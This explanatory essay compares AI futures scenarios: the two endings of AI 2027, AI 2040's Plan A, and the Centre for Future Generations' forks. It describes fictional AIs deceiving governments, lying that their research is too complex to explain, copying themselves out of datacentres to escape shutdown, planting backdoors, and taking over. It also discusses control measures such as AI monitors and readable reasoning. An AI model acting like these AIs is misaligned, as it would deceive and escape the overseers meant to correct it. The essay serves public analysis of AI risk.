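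3. Agent-4's discoveries have to be simple enough for people to understand.
4. The reasoning that Safer-1 writes down has to be the reasoning it actually uses.
5. There has to be a training method that instils the intended goals, and researchers have to find it within about three months of the vote.
6. Good goals have to survive two handovers, from Safer-2 to Safer-3 and from Safer-3 to Safer-4, while people lose the ability to check.
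7. Five rival companies have to give up their most valuable projects without going to court.
8. China has to stay out of a war that it is seriously considering, and DeepCent-2 has to prefer a bargain to a fight.
9. The committee has to hold together and keep the election reasonably fair, although some of its members fantasise about taking over the world.

The third, fourth and fifth conditions are mainly about what AI is like. The committee can give researchers time and staff to try to make neural networks easier to understand, but it can't ensure that they succeed. The seventh and eighth depend mostly on people outside the committee, such as rival executives and the Chinese leadership. In the story, then, a vote to slow down gives humanity only a chance of survival, even though a vote to continue is enough to doom it.

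In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger on the team, instead distinguishes the branches by whether the AIs use neuralese. They adopt it in the bad branch, whereas in the good one the companies see the danger and "stick with English". He hopes that real researchers considering neuralese will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity. But in the scenario, OpenBrain adopts neuralese in March 2027, seven months before the vote that separates the branches, and returns to English only afterwards. Following Alexander's advice would therefore change the shared opening. The main text of *AI 2027* also says that the whole story would be more optimistic if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English.

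### Two endings that look alike in 2028

An ordinary person could hardly tell the two endings of *AI 2027* apart for much of 2028. In the race ending, copies of Agent-5 in government manage the economy "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". The slowdown ending has almost the same sentence, with Safer-4 in place of Agent-5. In both endings, the surrounding text describes stratospheric growth, new medicines every week, and unusual generosity from AI-advised politicians toward people who have lost their jobs.

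The repetition across the two endings makes a good point, because an AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants to get rid of them later would both keep people happy in the meantime. In the race ending, most people believe in 2029 that somebody has solved alignment. Good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment when the AI gains so much by behaving well, which is why the researchers in the slowdown ending care about reading its thoughts.

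In both endings, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal that produces an AI called Consensus-1. In the race ending, the two AIs deceive both governments. In the slowdown ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is honest with the White House, but the Chinese government and the public in both countries are deceived. The deal also helps bring down the Chinese government two years later. How hopeful the slowdown ending is depends on the reader. The critical essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) describes it as utopia "from the US perspective" and the race ending as annihilation from any perspective.

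The slowdown also delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028. The President passes up a deal with China in the race ending and still chooses to race in the slowdown ending. The vote to slow down does give people a different line of AIs, whose early members they can read.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are careful to keep at least one important fact the same in both endings: Agent-4 claims that its research is too complicated for people, and the claim is partly false. In the race ending, people might have been able to use its discoveries to align it if anyone had forced it to explain them. The people who vote to slow down therefore don't face an easier technical problem, but they look for an answer that was also available to the people in the race ending.

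Both endings also leave a very small group in charge. In a footnote to the race ending, AI 2027 borrows the word "Conditioners" from the writer C. S. Lewis, who used it for people with the power to shape all later generations as they please. The footnote applies the word to the Agent-4 collective and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and to the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

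The biggest open question in the slowdown ending is whether the committee gives up this power. In a box headed "So who rules the future?", AI 2027 calls both answers plausible. Members who believe in democracy could alert Congress, and if the committee were divided, no faction could use the AIs against the rest of the country. Control might then pass to Congress and eventually to the public. On the other hand, ambitious members could purge their colleagues. Those who broke the law on the way up might fear what superintelligent investigators would find. The AI could also offer them a very safe plan for keeping power, perhaps one that left elections in place and steered public opinion.

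According to AI 2027, the committee most likely decided the matter in 2028, out of public view. The settlers of 2030 could therefore be citizens of a democracy or subjects of a dictatorship that will last indefinitely, and the story leaves this open. Most readers would probably want to know which before calling the ending happy.

### How the authors wrote it, and how their dates moved

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write AI 2027. They wrote the slowdown ending after the race ending and revised it several times. The slowdown ending starts with the misaligned AI and concentration of power already present where the story forks.

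The AI 2027 team also tried to write an ending closer to what they wanted. After publication, one of them told a reader that in this ending, both countries' leading projects would stop when they found clear evidence of misalignment, and people, not AIs, would negotiate a treaty to pause development. Researchers would then take one to twenty years, or longer, to solve alignment, and a large part of humanity would have a say in what the resulting AI should do. The team found it hard to make this feel realistic, so the published slowdown ending is the good outcome they could make most believable.

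*AI 2027* says twice that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation, adding the second time that the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". Its authors describe the ending as their best guess at how humanity could muddle through, with the help of luck and of "virtuous people winning power struggles". They think that Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something similar, and invite both to publish their own scenarios. A footnote, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *SE Gyges’ response to AI 2027*, addresses the worry that a vivid prediction can help bring itself about. In it, the authors deny trying to do this and hope that what they depict "does not come to pass", which, read literally, includes the slowdown ending.

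The authors' forecasts moved later after the scenario came out, then earlier again, and are now close to the story's dates. In the story, an AI that can do all of OpenBrain's coding arrives in March 2027, but Lifland's median date for such an AI was already 2030 when the scenario was published. In July 2025, the team revised its forecasting model, which moved the median a year and a half later. In November 2025, it added its note about the year in the title. By 2026, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project then shortened its forecasts sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers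 will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, which is the choice the committee faces in the story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of arrival in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Objections to each ending

The scenario reached readers well outside AI research, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended it. Many critics thought its dates were too early. Others accepted the dates, at least for the sake of argument, but doubted one of the endings.

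In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published Max Harms's essay *Thoughts on AI 2027*. The essay gives Harms's own views, not the institute's. Harms admired the scenario but called the race ending "the only realistic path presented". Harms considered the slowdown ending an exercise in hope that relies on "wildly optimistic miracles".

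Harms's most interesting reason is that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027*, so it will know that a committee might shut it down and will copy itself out of OpenBrain's datacentres as a precaution. Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered an escape, but thought the AI would lose more by being noticed than it would gain by escaping. They admitted they could be wrong. If Harms is right, an escape would change little in the race ending, where Agent-4 wins anyway, but would probably wreck the slowdown ending. In the discussion under *Thoughts on AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong, one reader suspected that *AI 2027* played down escape because future AIs would read it.

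Harms also worried that the researchers arrive at Safer-2 by repeatedly changing the training until the model's thoughts look right. Selecting hard for models that seem safe may produce one that is good at seeming safe. OpenBrain reduces this danger by not training the thoughts themselves to look nice, which Harms approved of. But some danger remains because OpenBrain still uses what it reads in the thoughts to choose the next training method.

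Harms's political objections are more mixed. Harms argues that leaders are used to managing people, so they would respond to a misaligned AI by asking for better oversight, not a different kind of mind. That seems quite likely, and the chief executive proposes roughly this before the vote. Harms also expected any country that rolled back its models to lose its lead. The story allows for this, because OpenBrain does lose its lead and recovers only by absorbing its rivals' computing power. Another objection is that the ending assumes people are too good at coordinating. This fits the rival American companies, which give in very easily, better than the two governments, which reach no agreement until their AIs make one for them.

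On LessWrong, one of the authors defended a side point, the prediction that highly capable AI would be fairly cheap by July 2027. AI 2027 had already acknowledged much of Harms's case against the slowdown ending in its own notices, including the ending's reliance on luck and optimistic assumptions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how unlikely the ending is. Harms guessed that it was even less realistic than the authors believed.

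Harms also expected several companies to stay nearly tied for the lead. The AI Futures Project later wrote such a scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind. The scenario also changes the slowdown ending's premise that OpenBrain discovers Agent-4's misalignment and shuts it down.

The race ending has critics too. Harms, who disagrees with its last step, expected a superintelligence to take control but didn't think it would need to kill everyone. It might instead stop relying on people and domesticate them, in a more extreme version of the corgi-like creatures. *My response to AI 2027* goes further and argues that the AI might well fail if it tried to kill everyone. In the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, yet the scenario's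 own chart shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. The essay argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to protect people's buildings and computers.

The argument doesn't depend on people winning, since an AI that already holds a comfortable position might not attack if there were a good chance of even partial failure. The essay also offers hope for cybersecurity, since developers could use superintelligent bug-finders to fix software before releasing it. People could also consult AIs loyal to them when another AI tries to persuade them of something.

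According to the essay, such defences work only if Consensus-1 does not control everyone's physical security, cannot hack all the defences at once, and does not dominate what people read and hear. In the race ending, it has captured governments and the media by 2030, and China's AI, the second strongest, has made a deal with the strongest. People have little protection because they have handed everything to an AI they trust. The scenario is therefore less careless than the essay suggests, but it requires every capable AI to end up opposed to humans.

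Alexander gives a reason to expect this in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Freely available models are a year or two behind the leading ones, and the scenario's jump to superintelligence takes only a year or two. The public's AIs are therefore still at about the level of 2025 models when the leading AIs pass human level. The dispute is therefore largely about speed. The essay's author, who expects a later date than 2027, says the case for defence gets stronger the longer AI takes.

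The same argument counts against the slowdown ending. If people are safer when several groups have strong AIs and strong defences, then putting half the world's AI computing power into one project is dangerous, even if that project is careful. *My response to AI 2027* points out that the slowdown path still leaves humanity's survival dependent on a single superintelligent mind staying aligned, and finds no clear way to step back from that position afterwards.

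## AI 2040 and its detailed hopeful path

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, fifteen months after *AI 2027*, to describe a future it would recommend. Until then, the only hopeful ending it had published was one it didn't endorse. In the introduction, the group writes that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than people within one to ten years, and that the industry has no adequate plan for controlling them. As far as it can tell, the companies' leaders understand this and carry on anyway, perhaps because each thinks that a rival, or Xi Jinping, would be worse. The group agrees that people should usually choose the lesser evil, but it did not want to campaign for anything with such a high chance of extinction or dictatorship, so it set out to describe something "actually good".

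The AI Futures Project describes the plan more modestly in the subtitle of its announcement, as the "least bad plan we currently know of". Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text but is not listed as an author, treats the plan as a minimum standard. In *Introducing Plan A*, he suggests asking any politician who proposes a datacentre ban or a job retraining programme where all this ends up and whether it is as good as Plan A.

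### The deal with China

The story begins much like *AI 2027* but moves more slowly. In 2027 and 2028, AI agents improve and their makers grow richer, but programmers still have jobs, mostly managing the agents. Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029, with superintelligence about a year away, the new president offers China a deal.

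China accepts the deal for reasons Alexander finds believable. Its leaders also fear losing control, and they are behind, so an enforced tie would suit them. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo compares the deal to the American and Soviet alliance in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, and the two sides would keep spying on each other.

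The two governments first have to find the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in countries that America or China can pressure. Most existing chips sit in datacentres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. Alexander reports that AI 2040 predicts inspectors will locate 98.5% of the chips. AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers install monitoring equipment. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new datacentre.

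After that there are two kinds of datacentre, as Kokotajlo explains in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*. One kind answers customers' questions and stays as private as datacentres are today, but the connections between its chips are too slow to train new models efficiently. In the other kind, companies train models and do research, all of which they must publish as it happens, and inspectors from several countries work on site. According to Axios, the companies keep secret only the model weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI.

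AI 2040 calls this "total research transparency". It lets each government check that the other is keeping its promises, and it lets outside scientists look for signs of misalignment. It also makes it harder for a company to give a chatbot with 100 million users a secret preference for one presidential candidate. Because anyone can read the recipes, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country still regulates its own companies, but if one government dislikes what another has approved, it can see the problem and complain, bargain or threaten.

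Publishing the recipes also helps anyone with hidden chips. The governments therefore hold back new algorithms and let AI improve mainly through more computing power, which a secret project could not copy. But if the deal collapsed after some years, perhaps in a war over Taiwan, both sides would race again with far more chips than they had in 2029. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast.

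AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the datacentres the other has built since the deal. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's chips. America could also build its new datacentres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that each side's troops could destroy the other's datacentres without attacking its home territory. If the deal broke down, both countries would then be left with roughly the chips they started with. Kokotajlo admits that governments might never agree on who gets to destroy what.

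### Why the pause ends in 2040

Alexander gives several reasons why the plan shouldn't slow AI down forever. Arms control agreements don't last. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, the treaty expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The owners of the missing 1.5% of chips could also eventually reach superintelligence, though AI 2040 calculates that this would take them more than a decade. And chips keep improving, so university computers might one day be powerful enough to train a dangerous AI, and nobody could inspect them all.

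The governments therefore let AI advance until the mid-2030s and then pause it at the level of the best human experts. Because these AIs may be misaligned, the governments rely on what researchers call control, which means limiting the damage that even a misaligned AI could do. The datacentres' outside connections are so slow that copying an AI's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything each AI does, and people read its chain of thought, which developers have kept readable because they are not in a hurry.

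Billions of these AIs then work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in ten years. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could plausibly solve it in a few years. If they fail, the pause continues.

In the story they succeed. Around 2040 people give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected and unelected leaders continue to make ordinary policy. The AIs build superintelligence soon afterwards. Alexander says the story ends this quickly for the sake of the narrative, and that people should let the AIs wait until 2100 if they ask to.

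### Work and income in the 2030s

The slowdown would still be the fastest economic change in history. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* puts economic growth at 50% in 2032, and the 80,000 Hours summary has it reaching about 85% by 2032–33. Governments limit growth to 100% a year by capping computing power and letting companies trade their allowances. They need a common limit because even small differences in growth compound. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise by a quarter every year and be about nine times as high after ten years.

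In AI 2040, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the decade. The population hardly changes, so the average person's wealth also rises about 200-fold. The Windfall Trust reports that critics dispute the assumptions behind such figures, particularly how much automated research speeds up progress and how quickly businesses would adopt the results.

By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, compared with about 60% of adults today. Americans live on a "citizen's dividend", which starts in 2033 at $25,000 per person per year. Brain proposed the same amount thirty years earlier, though his dollars would have bought more. He struggled to say where the money would come from, whereas *AI 2040* has an economy that doubles every year. By 2035 the dividend is $1.6 million, a 64-fold rise in two years, which is much faster than the cap on economic growth would suggest. *AI 2040* ties the dividend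 to the supply of computing power and adjusts the amounts for very steep falls in prices, so $1.6 million is hard to compare with a salary today.

In AI 2040, robots build new apartment blocks, and everyone who wants a good home can have one. Medicine cures various diseases. The most dramatic construction happens in special economic zones under heavy international monitoring, partly so that nobody can turn a cancer treatment into a weapon. Alexander points out that the zones also keep 200-storey factories away from people's homes. AI forecasters with good track records advise voters and politicians, which the authors hope will make government less rigid.

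Kokotajlo is less sure what this would feel like. He expects today's political factions to disappear and new ideologies, some based on ideas from AIs, to replace many of the old ones. People would still think at their usual speed, so society would change much more slowly than the speed of the AIs might suggest, though still very fast by human standards. Like Brain, he worries that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". In *Manna* this leads to the dormitories. Plan A tries to protect people from that neglect through the dividend, the spread of AI across many companies, and rules that let the public see what values those companies put into their AIs.

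### Plans D, C, B and S

The scenario has a flowchart of the president's options in 2029. Under Plan D, for "default", American companies race as fast as they can and put AIs in charge of research, weapons and factories. Under Plan C, "burn the lead", the government adds safety rules but must keep them mild enough for America to stay ahead of China. America's lead is about six months, so Plan C gains a few months at most. Plan B combines Plan C with efforts to slow China down, perhaps through strict export controls or by sabotaging or bombing Chinese datacentres. Plan S is "shut it all down".

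Each alternative has its own short scenario. In Plans D, C and B, America and China negotiate, but the talks fail because America refuses to let China check American compliance. Both countries keep racing, and in Plan B they also come into conflict. One author said in the comments on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong post that he wrote the short scenarios in less detail and left their endings ambiguous.

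AI 2040 says in its introduction that people are unlikely to keep effective control of their AIs if the race continues. It also predicts that if a company does align its AI, a tiny group, or one person, will command the only army of superintelligences for some months and have options that amount to taking over the world.

Their case against Plan S is more tentative. They expect any ban to break down eventually and the race to resume. A ban would also give up the benefits of expert-level AI, and a secret project could slowly overtake a world that had stopped. But they call Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A", and Kokotajlo says he might switch to it if he came to believe governments could keep such a deal going for decades. If a ten-year slowdown depended on simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party, he would want something faster than Plan A.

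The group has also tried these choices out in about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play presidents, companies and AIs. Most start with a race and end with superintelligence about a year later, in a world that misaligned AIs could easily take over. In one, AIs from several companies warned that they couldn't safely build their successors, and their human bosses told them to hurry up. Around ten exercises started with America and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. The exercises provide some evidence about the politics but very little about alignment, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned.

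### What the authors recommend and what they predict

Kokotajlo wants readers to treat everything in the scenario as a prediction except the main recommendations, which the authors list in a supplement. For example, the open research and the datacentres in Mongolia are recommendations, and the 8% employment rate is what the authors think would follow.

Some details of the story mix recommendation with prediction. For example, Americans get a larger dividend than foreigners. AI 2040 recommends a dividend and foreign aid, but Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run. He made them unequal because he thinks a real American government would. He told Rodriguez that he feels "a bit bad" about how hard it is to tell the recommendations from the predictions.

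This division makes Plan A a different sort of story from the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which started with a chosen outcome and then found a route to it. Plan A starts with chosen actions and works out what would follow from them. This is more useful to a government, which can choose its actions but can't control events such as Agent-4's copies contradicting each other.

The policies are also very different. The slowdown ending, which was the group's hopeful ending in 2025, has a four-month delay and a continuing race against China. That is roughly what the newer scenario calls Plan C, one of the plans the group rejected in 2026.

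### Scenario scrutiny

AI 2040 presents its plan as a story instead of a list of policies to test the plan through scenario scrutiny. A policy passes this test only if someone can write a detailed and plausible story in which it makes the world better.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests asking two questions at every step. The first is what happens next. A plan to "beat China" to advanced AI, for instance, usually stops at victory and leaves out what America would do with its lead before China caught up. The second is whether the world is in equilibrium, with everyone in the story doing what best serves their interests given what everyone else is doing. A treaty its members would be eager to cheat on fails this test unless the writer explains why they don't.

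The test exposed a weakness in Plan A while the authors were still writing it. They wanted America and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outdo human programmers. Then they realised that neither country could safely trust such an agreement without equipment for checking it, and that much of this equipment did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story, and this also changed what they were asking governments to do now.

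Kokotajlo has since said that the plan would be possible without the new equipment. Inspectors could visit every datacentre and touch the chips to check that they were cold. But the chips would earn nothing until the monitored datacentres were working, which he thinks would take six to eighteen months. Few governments would willingly accept that delay, so the crash programme still seems important.

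A policy can pass the test and still be bad. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should insist on seeing but which isn't enough reason to hire the builder. Writing a story can also make its author overconfident, because people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it.

AI 2040 misses at least one problem. In the story, America does almost nothing serious to regulate its own companies before it approaches China, and Kokotajlo now thinks this is the wrong order. China would be more likely to believe an American president who had already accepted some sacrifices at home, and domestic rules would offer some protection if the talks dragged on. He changed his mind mostly because of other people's feedback, which is a good reason to publish scenarios.

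### The odds

According to the 80,000 Hours summary of the interview, the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, where one bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death.

That leaves an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe if governments adopt the plan. The chance that they adopt it and the world avoids catastrophe is therefore between about 4% (0.05 × 0.85) and 17% (0.20 × 0.85). Even then, the world could end up a long way from the 2040 in the story. The range also excludes good futures that people might reach by another path.

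The 15% matters more than the 5–20% to anyone deciding whether to support the plan. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on us under current conditions. If both estimates are roughly right, Plan A would remove most of the danger. But they are rough personal judgements by one of the plan's designers.

By early August, Lawfare was introducing Kokotajlo as someone who had already revised the estimate of adoption. A petition from 1,000 employees of AI companies had encouraged him. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly supported the petition.

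The story's deal begins in 2029, but the group now thinks AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the authors from the day after the release, says that secret projects become much more worrying if the deal starts when an intelligence explosion is well under way.

### Objections to the politics

Plan A needs several unlikely things to happen together. Kokotajlo thinks that a major deal with China is unlikely, that governments are unlikely to make companies go much slower, and that total research transparency is probably the least likely of all. *Additional research for Plan A* says the plan "probably won't happen", whichever year superintelligence is due.

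Tóth Csaba, a reader who commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement, admired the scenario's detail but thought it left out some of its political assumptions. He argued that politicians would have to accept by 2028 that AI policy is inseparable from competition with China, although most of them see the two as unrelated. He also asked why no candidate in the story proposes that the government take over the AI companies, which are unpopular. He thought this would be a simpler slogan than anything in Plan A, and that a government that believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to want private companies to control it.

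AI 2040's flowchart omits a government takeover. This seems to be a real gap, because a takeover could produce the monopoly that the authors most want to avoid. Kokotajlo's general reply to doubts about feasibility is that people in Washington know what is possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. He is probably right, but a takeover could also become more feasible in that time.

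The AI researcher Richard Ngo titled his critique of AI 2040 *Selective optimism*. AI 2040 openly acknowledges that it is selectively optimistic about America, but its hopeful path requires America to keep making good choices for a long time. A deal that starts in 2029 has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, so AI 2040 has to assume that each winner wants to keep it.

### Objections to the society

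Other readers disliked the ending, in which superintelligences help to plan humanity's future among the stars. Kokotajlo says that many were "really freaked out" by it. *AI 2040* keeps most of this material in an epilogue and a supplement because the team feared that officials in Washington would find it weird. One reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum still thought the piece was too "out there" to persuade policymakers, who have never heard of acausal trade (bargaining between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other).

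Kokotajlo half regrets including the ending. He thinks people are right to be alarmed, and hopes that those who dislike it will work out what they want instead. In the LessWrong discussion, another reader asked how the AIs become wise enough to help settle moral questions on this scale. One author agreed that this might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

Rodriguez's more immediate worry was that a president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse the powers Plan A gives governments to decide which algorithms are safe and how companies may use their computing power. Kokotajlo called this "totally false". Without an intelligence explosion, he argued, a six-month lead doesn't let anyone take over the world, and a president who gave AIs a secret agenda would have to do it in public view. His argument is strong while the research stays open, but weaker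 if a president stops publishing it. In one of the tabletop exercises, the AIs were aligned, but the American president still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

### Objections to the treaty

A LessWrong reader who doubted that regulators could hold back algorithms criticised AI 2040 in a humorous short story. India's leading company publishes a paper about making its AI smoother to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an ocean datacentre is harming the fish. By the time it contacts India, several companies have copied the technique. Later there are signs that AIs are scheming more, but the president is busy with a war and a speech about the fish.

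The reader concluded that this kind of regulation could at most halve the pace of progress, and that the least careful countries would come out ahead. Co-author Romeo Dean has accepted part of this. The team hoped that companies would put less effort into new algorithms if they had to publish them, but Dean agreed on a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

The same reader preferred to destroy the chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories, all of which governments can count. If the deal then failed, rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years. One author replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better. His main doubt was about secret projects, because a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be a minor nuisance in a world full of datacentres but could be decisive in a world without them.

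Another LessWrong reader made nearly the opposite complaint, that the plan focuses too much on datacentres. If researchers may publish freely, someone might discover an algorithm so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and then no treaty about chips would help. This reader wanted to restrict the sharing of AI research the way governments restrict nuclear secrets. The authors answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe, but they were open to stricter rules with enough political support.

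Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, criticised the large stock of computing power that builds up under the plan, calling it "dry tinder" because it would make any later race much faster. The plan's main protection against this is mutually assured compute destruction, which works only if someone actually destroys the datacentres during a crisis. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests limiting computing power instead of algorithms, and notes that governments could enforce this more easily.

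The group has seen a crude version of that alternative fail in a tabletop exercise. Governments restricted computing power but did not require companies to publish their research. Few people could work with advanced AIs, so alignment made little progress over several years. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice. This doesn't rule out Davidson's approach, because open research might have helped, but it suggests that a pause does little good unless people use the time to work on alignment.

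## Scenarios with more than one fork

*AI 2040* branches mainly on what an American president decides in 2029, while CFG starts from two variables that no single leader controls. The first is speed. AI that automates AI research may bring rapid progress towards general-purpose agents, or progress may level off and leave people with narrower tools. The second is concentration, meaning whether one dominant developer or several competing ones build the most advanced AI. Each of CFG's five scenarios splits into two paths, which makes ten endings.

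### From two variables to ten endings

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes how experts in foresight workshops typically pick the two factors they are most unsure about and combine them to get four themes. Its example, simplified from an exercise at the oil company Shell before the 1973 embargo, combines whether the oil cartel holds together with whether the Middle East goes to war. If the cartel holds and war breaks out, importers face an embargo. If the cartel splits and the region stays at peace, growth continues. The method makes it easy to say how any two of the stories differ.

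CFG has five scenarios, although its two variables, with two values each, give only four combinations. Three of the five (Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off) belong in the fast half and differ mostly in what governments do. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the full text of the scenarios, describes the two variables as a useful guide but acknowledges that they are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate.

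The Centre for Future Generations derived its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, according to its notes on the method. The questions included whether AI will make AI research at least three times as fast, whether anyone will find a reliable way to give very capable AI its developer's goals, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, will sign a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI. Together they have 512 possible sets of answers. The team threw out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, an American company can't be a year ahead of everyone while America leads China by less than a year. The team grouped the rest into about ten storylines and wrote a shared opening for those that began in much the same way.

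Twenty outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, commented on the drafts, and their feedback changed some of the endings. The arms race originally led to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff, and the team kept both outcomes, so this fork exists partly because well-informed people disagreed about what would happen.

| Scenario | What separates the paths | Better path | Worse path |
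|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Whether a record-breaking training run disappoints | *A bright winter*: investors flee, but cheap AI tools stay useful | *Decentralised mayhem*: hackers everywhere use an open model without its safeguards |
| Big AI | Whether America's limits on open models also bind Europe | *The agent economy*: AI agents raise growth modestly, and many office workers struggle | *Silicon blackmail*: American firms suspend services in Europe in a dispute over regulation |
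| Diplomacy | Whether alignment research catches up | *Licensed utopia*: a treaty lets a few licensed firms build advanced AI | *Unstable pause*: rivalry wears away a ban on releasing new models |
| Arms race | Whether China blockades Taiwan or invades it | *Multipolar world*: America, China and Europe keep an uneasy truce | *Hot war*: largely automated armies fight, and America threatens to use nuclear weapons |
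| Take-off | Whether AIs that seem loyal really are | *The cognitive revolution*: people live in abundance but no longer steer | *Loss of control*: AIs take over and confine people to safe zones |

CFG labels the paths only A and B. In *Advanced AI Futures*, a short summary of the set, Wolf (2025) describes them as optimistic or pessimistic, as most readers probably would. These labels fit Plateau slightly awkwardly, because its better path is the one in which the technology falls short of expectations.

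### Diplomacy from beginning to end

Diplomacy is the closest of the five to Plan A, since both include a deal between America and China in 2029. CFG states four assumptions before the story starts: AI speeds up its own improvement, AI systems learn to deceive faster than developers can correct them, a well-publicised incident pushes governments to cooperate, and public anxiety makes governments act.

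In September 2027, a company called FrontierAI releases Nova, a general-purpose agent. Months earlier, while helping engineers with cybersecurity, Nova had planted backdoors in the company's systems. After the release, a user keeps telling it to make quick money from cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of its backdoors, copies itself to rented servers and runs scams from there. It makes about $140,000 before FrontierAI and the US military's Cyber Command shut the copies down.

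Governments respond far more strongly than the amount of money involved would suggest. The American president asks companies to pause new releases, and at a summit in Washington in early 2028 countries agree to pool funds for alignment research. Companies then go back to building stronger models. In February 2029, another American company, EthosAI, announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to get around the safeguards, but a single success could help terrorists make a bioweapon. EthosAI asks the American and Chinese governments to ban more capable models altogether, including those that companies use only internally. The two countries' leaders agree only to bar their companies from releasing such models, so the companies may keep developing them in private.

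The paths separate here, although no single event divides them. In the better one, alignment research succeeds. AI coders help make safeguards harder to bypass, so both countries allow new models to run in their most secure datacentres. In October 2029, FrontierAI finds a way to detect deception inside a model. Six months later, researchers solve scheming by having older, trusted models check newer ones. After a year of debate, dozens of countries sign a treaty that licenses AI companies, caps what their models can do and shares out the revenue from a 25% tax on the companies. By the end of 2032, the world economy is growing by 7% a year. "Utopia" overstates the result, because unemployment is rising in some regions and many people worry about the power of the few licensed firms.

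In the worse path, a change in training means that most leading models no longer reason in text that people can read. The ban on releases also keeps academics and foreign institutes from studying the strongest models, and the US government hesitates to share them even with trusted outsiders. Alignment research falls behind. Diplomats discuss a full pause, but nobody is sure that monitoring equipment would detect cheating. In July 2031, FrontierAI's chief executive asks a new president to reconsider, and the government approves a twelve-month pilot in sealed government computing clusters. China does the same within days, and generals on both sides treat the pilots as a race. The story ends there, with everyone alive and people still in charge.

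The better path has three dated stages to the worse path's two, and it is noticeably longer. But its most important step, the deception detector, is a breakthrough that arrives without explanation. The steps in the worse path are better connected. The ban keeps researchers away from the models, so safety work lags, and as a result nobody can make a good case for relaxing the ban. CFG doesn't explain how European academics in the better path got around the same ban early enough to help.

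Plateau has the opposite balance. "A bright winter" has one dated stage and "Decentralised mayhem" has five, though a calm couple of years probably needs less explaining than a global wave of cybercrime.

### A fork that nobody chooses

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* has only one fork, but it is a useful comparison because the fork depends on CFG's first variable, the speed of progress. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, wrote it over three Sundays and published it in November 2025. In January 2033, a leading American company fully automates its coding. The story then forks based on which new kind of algorithm the company starts to develop.

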